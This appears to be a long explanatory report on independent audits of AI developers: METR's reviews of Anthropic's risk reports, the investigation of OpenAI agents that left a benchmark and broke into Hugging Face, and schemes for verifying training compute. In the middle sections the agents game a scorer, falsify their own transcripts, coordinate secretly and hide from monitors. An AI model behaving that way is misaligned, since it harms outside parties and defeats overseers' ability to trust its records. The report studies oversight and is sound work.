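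Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model try to distort its test results at any point in training. A third was that the model's chain of thought was not misleadingly innocent, for example because training had penalised it for writing about deception. METR had already tried the idea with OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results for GPT-5.

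The answers were Anthropic's own statements, but METR made wrong answers riskier for the company. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one person, which is a weak check on ten assumptions. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the answers.

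METR learned more by asking for details. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked how much, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The request led Anthropic to check an assumption, which is probably the most common way for an audit at this depth to find a mistake. METR had not caught anyone lying or inspected any training records.

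Other assumptions stayed closer to the bottom of the ranking. Anthropic supplied evidence that its monitors were accurate. METR considered testing them on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but decided against it after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. Anthropic also said it had received no whistleblower reports of sabotage-related violations of its safety policy. It shared estimates of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR could not directly verify those estimates.

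METR agreed with the overall conclusion and the first general claim, and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could catch. Training that discouraged the model from writing such thoughts down would make this more likely, which is why the corrected answer about training pressure mattered. METR also thought the model might have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them, which would weaken Anthropic's alignment tests. It found that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data, which current models might already manage if the company took no precautions.

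METR still considered the risk low, citing its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. So much of its agreement depended on the first general claim, that the model was not good enough at long tasks. That claim provides less support as models become more capable, even if the rest of the argument stays the same.

Readers saw the argument after Anthropic had fixed many of the issues listed in an earlier draft of METR's review. That draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because of these fixes. METR could not publish the answers to the checklist. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and asked for no changes.

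### The reviews of 2026

METR's later reviews were more critical of Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, this time for Claude Opus 4.6, but found several supporting claims weak. METR was confident partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on Anthropic's argument, but it is unavailable before a release and is little help in detecting a model that would misbehave only rarely or only inside the company.

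In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the risk that models might take over research and development. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low, partly because it relied on staff surveys. The finding does not establish whether the risk is low. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

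Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026, and according to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed two of its sections separately. The review of 20 October covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. As in 2025, METR accepted the conclusion more readily than the reasoning. Readers told only that the auditor "agreed" will miss this difference, which matters because the same reasoning will be applied to the next model.

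The review of 5 November again concerned automated research, and this time METR had figures to recalculate. Anthropic had said it would need stronger precautions once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August report said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR compared the public report with the private version and with other internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR got 1.97 when it recalculated the acceleration from the private figures.

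Anthropic's statement was literally consistent with that result, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed that the company was almost at its own threshold. The margin was also too small to mean much. A separate METR assessment published the same day, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data, put the acceleration in test scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Data that imprecise cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic later wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

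METR also had to weigh what staff told it. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

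### What a redaction statement covers

An auditor who has seen more than the public can at least tell readers what kind of material is missing. For the 2025 sabotage report, METR commented on the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions relatively small and justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could take the unmarked text as complete.

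METR identified only two redactions that mattered to its assessment: the estimate of effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It thought Anthropic was right to withhold both. But METR had been unable to verify the compute estimate, so readers had to rely on METR, which had relied on Anthropic. An auditor can confirm in a redaction statement that a hidden number exists and supports the conclusion without giving any evidence that the number is correct.

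Redaction limits some audits much more than others, as two METR statements from 2026 show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In METR's 11-week assessment published in November, by contrast, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A German version of the assessment on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that METR listed which key evidence it could and could not discuss, and that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid.

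Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other companies accelerate too. That is a serious reason, but Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in secrecy, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

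The redactions also distorted the debate that followed. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published test scores fit an acceleration of only about 1.4 times, if one allows for a single jump from the unusually large training run behind the model Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Both could be right, because even a sound criticism of the published scores does not address the redacted evidence. METR did disclose that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, so readers know which way that evidence points but cannot judge how strong it is.

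A redaction statement also does not cover evidence that was never in the document, or anything the developer never showed the auditor. In its May review, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's report relied on non-public evidence, and METR had not reviewed the decision to leave it out. A developer can therefore publish a report with no redactions and still keep the most important evidence for it private.

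### Reports that an outsider can check

A developer's claims are easier to audit if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology. They write that developers often leave out basic details of their methods or alter a published test without clearly explaining the change. OpenAI, for example, made a multiple-choice biology test open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders cannot interpret the score unless the company documents the new version well.

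The STREAM checklist has six parts, covering the threat, the test and its scoring, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Developers should give the exact version they tested, the safeguards that were active and the number of test runs. They should also state what results would have disproved their conclusion and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. METR had similarly suggested in 2025 that Anthropic spell out which evidence would change the conclusion if it had come out differently.

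Requiring developers to report the number of runs makes cherry-picking harder. A developer that publishes only its lowest score must then either disclose the other runs or make a false statement that an auditor can check against the logs.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could follow every item and still run a poor test, though outsiders would more easily see that it was poor. Because some details would help people who want to build weapons, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then depend on the independent body much as they depend on METR when Anthropic redacts a document.

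Auditors also need to report their own tests carefully. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide for an international network of evaluators, recommends giving a confidence interval with almost every result. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%. For a model that gets 87 right, the range is about 79% to 92%, so the four extra answers are weak evidence that it is better. The guide also recommends that evaluators disclose their ties to the developer and keep many test questions private.

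### Wording the conclusion

To return to the hacking test, imagine that the auditor has run the company's 100 tasks once each and the model has completed 12. The auditor has also compared the model with the public product, but has neither fine-tuned it nor studied its training. An overstated conclusion might read:

> We independently verified that the company's new model is below the danger threshold and cannot carry out cyberattacks.

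The evidence supports this instead:

> Over three weeks, we ran the company's 100 hacking tasks once each on its new model, using the company's own tools and with the classifiers switched off. The model refused none of the tasks and completed 12. We estimate that it would complete 7% to 20% of similar tasks (95% confidence interval), below the company's limit of 25%. The release record lists the same checkpoint for this model and the public product. We found no significant difference between their outputs, although such comparisons can miss small changes. We accepted without checking the company's statement that it had not trained the model to do badly on these tasks. We did not try further training or other tools, and we did not assess how closely the tasks resemble real attacks.

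The short version uses "cannot" even though the model completed 12 of the tasks. It also treats the company's own limit as the point where danger begins, an assumption nobody tested, and the word "independently" obscures the company's role in supplying the tasks and tools. If someone later fine-tunes the model and it completes 40 of the tasks, the short version will be wrong, while the long version will still be true.

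## What could outside investigators establish at OpenAI in summer 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task is a "capture the flag" exercise that the model must solve by exploiting a specific software flaw. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which use a computer to work through a task on their own, and switched off some of the usual safeguards. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly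 the next day.

### Seven questions and six days

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail.

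The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. By the end, it had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised. It could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. It also could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model. METR took no fee but accepted free use of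 OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work.

This access fits none of the levels that Charnock and colleagues describe. The team read internal records that few outsiders see, but it lacked even black-box access to the main model. It could therefore study the agents' past actions but not test their future behavior.

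### What the agents were after

About 1,200 agents used the message board and left more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But after reading the public paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have simply submitted the flags. Until the report came out, most people thought the agents had wanted the answers to the test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* admits that its columnist had made this mistake since the first news of the attack.

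The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and rated this as the main motive for about 60. For about 30, it rated the main motive as the search for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The order of events is firmer evidence for the interest in the scorer. Before the attack began, one agent had extracted a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the generated one, so stealing answers would have gained the agents little.

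OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, instead emphasizes attempts to look up solutions online, which it describes as a primary driver of the incident, though it acknowledges that many agents carried on for days after they had the correct flag. The two accounts agree more closely on what triggered the agents' behavior. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

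Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not print it either, but they reported that the instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw. Readers can therefore rule out that OpenAI told the agents to win by any means.

### How each visit changed the picture

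OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200 others. It got the full copy of the message board only late on the last day. The team warned in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how complete the material was. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a proposal for a wider set of data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set, saying that the rest would take substantial time to assemble.

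During the second visit, the investigators found a way to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. If no transcript showed a message being written, the agent that wrote it was probably missing from the set. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent responsible for only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out most of what happened.

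For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts under a simple rule that the agent must have interacted with the main board during the incident. The team drew another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the enlarged set, 93 of them to the exact action. This is a rare practical way to test whether the supplied records are complete, and it worked because the investigators had two records of the same events to compare. But both records were tied to the same board, so an agent that took part without ever using the board would be missing from both. The team's scans did find some communication elsewhere, which it judged to be a small minority.

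The investigators discovered only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the team had published after the two days originally planned, readers would not have learned about the falsification or how the agents' large joint projects had developed.

### What lay outside the agreement

The agreement excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. On these questions, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

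Some of the most serious matters fell outside the investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. That decision fell within the investigators' dates, but their questions covered only the agents' conduct, not the company's. The agents later also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that by 19 July they had administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets.

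The team saw one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI says a rebuild on that date erased the message board then in use. According to the technical report, OpenAI had preserved the old system's storage, so some of the board's messages may survive, and an investigation with a wider scope could have asked OpenAI about them.

The team also could not investigate whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. Less than two weeks after its report, at least one similar episode came to light. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki over about two months. The agents had used it to swap tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters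 had reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. The company replied that the episode resembled incidents it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for such disclosures.

According to the METR and Redwood report, several researchers told the team that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The terms of the investigation kept the team from pursuing the pattern these interviews suggested. People with no access to OpenAI then found part of it in a public website's edit history.

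### Falsified records

At least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, over 7%, contained false entries that the agents themselves had produced. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause, because a different command had run in its place. Auditors normally worry that the company may have edited its logs, but OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign that it had.

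Every case the investigators found was a small test of this kind and easy to spot. The data cannot settle whether there were also more careful falsifications, which would be harder to find. In the reasoning the investigators read, the agents always described the scorer as the target of the deception and never human readers. That is only partly reassuring, since a person reviewing the incident would read the same transcripts. The automatic search for false entries missed some that the team knew about from other evidence, so the true share is probably higher than 7%.

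Wijk and colleagues give a reasonable argument that no large-scale falsification took place. The agents would have had to progress from crude tests to changes that left no trace, and the team would expect to have seen intermediate attempts. The agents left their chains of thought alone, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read them, so investigators could read an agent's delight that a fake had worked alongside the fake. Future auditors cannot count on this, since an agent that wanted to mislead people would have good reason to be careful about its reasoning too.

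The investigators saw many attempts to erase past entries from transcripts, but none that succeeded by 13 July. However, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not exclude it. The best protection against such tampering is a record that the agents could not reach. For example, Hugging Face separately reported that it cut the intruders off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

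### AI analysts reviewing AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then read selected passages and checked what they could.

The analysts made obvious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also too readily accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first might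 have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the incident, since about 5% of the agents were running it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but wrote that they might have missed them and that reading the transcripts could have biased the model in the agents' favor. Using an analyst model from another company would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system process its transcripts, and that model might be just as likely to accept false claims in them.

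These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. A person can check a striking passage that an analyst brings up by reading it, but a search that finds nothing is harder to check. The report depends on such searches for its claims that agents rarely tried to deceive humans and that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, none of which did. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that the work would have been impossible in the time available without the analysts.

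### Was it independent?

Critics mostly blamed the terms, which OpenAI had largely set. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. He called for an investigation by dozens of people who have no such relationship and as much time as they need. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, somewhat like the boards that investigate air accidents.

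Politicians took up the complaint. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company whether it had refused the investigators anything they requested and why it had provided data for such a short period.

The investigators reply that OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, answered their questions openly and twice gave them more data than it had planned to. They call this "an excellent precedent". They also concede part of Krueger's point. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

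The terms also fell short of what METR had asked for. In July, shortly before the agreement with OpenAI, METR had proposed how to investigate serious incidents involving AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead such an investigation or review it in depth. They would run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

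At OpenAI, the team got the interviews and, by the third visit, a nearly complete set of transcripts. It could not run the main model, and the agreement left out two of the proposal's central questions: how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The six days at OpenAI were much closer to the narrower first investigations that the proposal allowed for, which establish basic facts quickly, than to the full investigation it described.

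## How can outsiders check what happened during training?

The investigators at OpenAI could read what the agents had done but could not study how training had led them to behave that way. Training is harder to audit than a finished model because an auditor can retest the model, while a large training run happens once, over weeks or months on thousands of chips. Afterwards, an outsider has the final weights and whatever records the developer kept.

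Repeating a training run to check it is rarely practical. It would take as much computing as the original, and developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). A government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*). Even then, the weights would not match exactly, because chips round numbers and add them up in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences accumulate. So an auditor who gets different weights cannot conclude that the developer lied.

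The developer's account can also be wrong without anyone lying. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI aims to keep chains of thought out of the grading, because a model that loses points for writing about misconduct may learn to stop writing about it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI's graders saw the chains of thought anyway during some of the training of recent models. Anthropic had made the same mistake with three models, in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Until the companies noticed, they could have sincerely told an auditor that this had not happened.

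### Adding up what the chips did

Compute accounting starts from the hardware, which is harder to misdescribe than a training method. The auditor estimates how much arithmetic the developer's chips did in a given period and subtracts the work the developer has declared. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which discusses how cloud companies could check on their customers, gives the basic formula:

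compute = peak rate of one chip × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. The compute estimate can have legal consequences because, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold and keep records of how it estimated the figure.

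Suppose a developer ran 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Shavit puts the peak rate of an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The auditor can then calculate:

- Chip time: 10,000 chips × 2,160 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours.
- Most the chips could have done: 21.6 million × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Estimated actual work, at 40% utilisation: 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
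- Declared work: 2.0 × 10²⁵ for one large training run and 0.8 × 10²⁵ for experiments and serving customers, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ in total.
- Unexplained remainder: 0.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If these figures are right, any undeclared run on those chips used at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. But if utilisation was 50%, the chips did 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the undeclared remainder grows to 1.1 × 10²⁵, enough for a hidden run above the threshold. If the auditor assumes 35%, the total falls to 2.7 × 10²⁵, and the developer seems to have declared more computation than its chips performed.

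Errors of this size are likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the task, hardware and software, with about 50% common in training. Measuring the chips' electricity use does not remove the uncertainty, because chips often repeat a calculation during training, which is faster than fetching the stored result from memory. They therefore do more arithmetic than the declared run strictly needs.

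Baker and colleagues propose, among other methods, counting chip-hours and assuming that the developer worked efficiently. In the example, the declared work needs 15.6 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation, which leaves 6 million unexplained. Under this assumption, a dishonest developer can gain little by pretending to be inefficient. But an honest developer that achieved only 40% would have spent 3.9 million of the unexplained hours on declared work and would have trouble proving it. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the assumed utilisation at a level that developers can reach in practice, and helping them reach it.

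The subtraction also assumes that the declared work is genuine, but a developer can exaggerate how much computing a declared run needed and hide another run in the difference. The total covers only chips the auditor knows about, so it would not include a cluster rented elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore describes a stricter version, in which the developer proves what each workload was and shows that the workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Even this version would do little to detect small runs. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can cause serious harm with far fewer chips than his monitoring scheme could detect.

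A power meter can provide evidence independent of the developer's records. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls fairly regularly. Running models for customers produces a less regular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that took at least two readings a second. Five minutes of data were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. When the simulated operator used the most effective disguise they found, at least 87% of runs could still be detected from a day of readings. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

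The power readings did not come from a real data centre, and other software with a similar pattern of power use can set off the alarm. The meter also cannot identify what the model is learning. It would be most useful at a site that the developer says it uses only to serve customers, because any large training run there would contradict that claim.

### Committing first, re-running later

An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and someone else re-runs some of the steps. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this mainly to settle who had trained a stolen model and to check work that a model's owner had outsourced to other computers. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop cheats who would fake a log only if that took less computing than training. Choi and colleagues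 adapted the idea to deal with a developer that has trained a model on forbidden data and will spend heavily to hide it.

A full scheme, combining their proposals with later ones, works like this:

1. The developer computes a hash of every item in the training data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the item.
2. The developer combines these hashes with a random number to make a "seed". A public program turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer cannot choose either to fit a false story.
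3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the auditor a hash of each. It can no longer change a checkpoint without the auditor noticing.
4. Only then does a random draw select which segments of the run the auditor will check.
5. For each selected segment, the developer hands over the checkpoint at the start, the data and the settings. The auditor confirms that they match the hashes, re-runs the segment and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

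The comparison has to allow for rounding differences. If W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W the recorded checkpoint at the end and Ŵ the auditor's result, Choi and colleagues use

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. If both versions moved 10 units from the start and ended 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a limit, which previous honest repetitions can help to set.

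Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so Choi and colleagues added a lighter test that an auditor can apply to every segment. Models are slightly better at predicting text they have just trained on than similar text they have never seen. The auditor takes the model's average prediction error on unseen text and subtracts its error on a given piece of training text. The difference should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that piece. If the developer made up the checkpoint, it doesn't jump. Checking 1% of the data this way, together with the checks on the seed, takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The experiments used language models with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training.

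The memorisation test cannot detect data the developer left off the list, because the auditor has no text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of a run, the test did not detect the change, but re-running the segment did. If undeclared data is spread through the whole run, re-running a few random segments will probably expose it. This check could miss a modest amount confined to a few segments, or the handful of items needed to plant a backdoor.

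The scheme also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. The scheme therefore can't cover the stage at which the graders saw the chains of thought.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that later work found a way to cheat the earliest version of the check, by Jia and colleagues. A cheat could construct logs that pass it using less computation than honest training takes. Choi and colleagues designed the fixed seed and the memorisation test to block the ways of cheating then known, but say their defences are not provably robust. Baker and colleagues add that the training code may itself be designed to deceive, so the auditor has to examine the code as well as run it.

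Two projects from 2026 made re-running more practical, though in settings much easier than a frontier audit. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addressed the case where an auditor's chips differ from the trainer's. It measured how far honest repetitions diverge on ten graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) and treated larger differences as signs of cheating. With fixed training settings, the method wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results and caught every form of cheating tested. In a test on the open model Qwen3, the checks added 14.3% to total computation. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of almost 2,000.

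However, Su and colleagues assume that a customer supplies the data, specifies the procedure and hires someone else to run it. They also assume that most members of the auditing committee are honest, and don't keep the data private in a dispute. A frontier developer under audit owns the data, chooses the procedure and wants to keep both secret.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an auditor could examine summary statistics from each training step instead of re-running the training. Their detectors caught strong tampering with the steps. But fabricated runs that copied genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only re-running exposed them. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the auditor first trained a reference model. This was practical because the models had at most 500,000 parameters. Re-running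 the selected segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so most of the computation went to the statistical screening that missed the fabricated runs.

### Records signed by the hardware

Re-running training shows that the declared run could have produced the checkpoint. Hardware attestation is meant to show what the chips actually ran, and it lets each side check the software in a secure enclave. A secure chip uses a secret key to sign a record of what ran, which often includes hashes of the inputs and outputs. Anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine.

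*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that signs hashes of the dataset, the finished model and its test results as the work proceeds. An auditor who later receives one of these files can check it against the signed hash, which would expose a developer that swapped the dataset after training. The auditor could not tell from the hash alone what the dataset contains, including whether any of it is harmful.

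Shavit proposed building the record-keeping into the chips. Each chip would pause at random times, about every ten days on average in his calculations, and save a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer would later have to produce a training record that leads to exactly those weights, which it could hardly do for a run it wanted to hide. Shavit also wants inspectors to examine a random selection of chips, since someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away.

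*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, to connect a test result to the model customers receive. After running the test, the enclave signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, each answer comes with a signed record that the audited model produced it. Such a record is much stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs, which can miss small substitutions.

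In one of Amazon's enclaves, the prototype ran a compressed version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80, mostly because the prototype ran on general-purpose processors. Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but noted that such an enclave could not yet span several GPUs.

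Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the secure hardware, in this case Amazon. Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the questions. Schnabl and colleagues tested a finished model on a single machine, but to attest a frontier training run, a developer would need similar protection across thousands of connected chips.

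### Proof by mathematics alone

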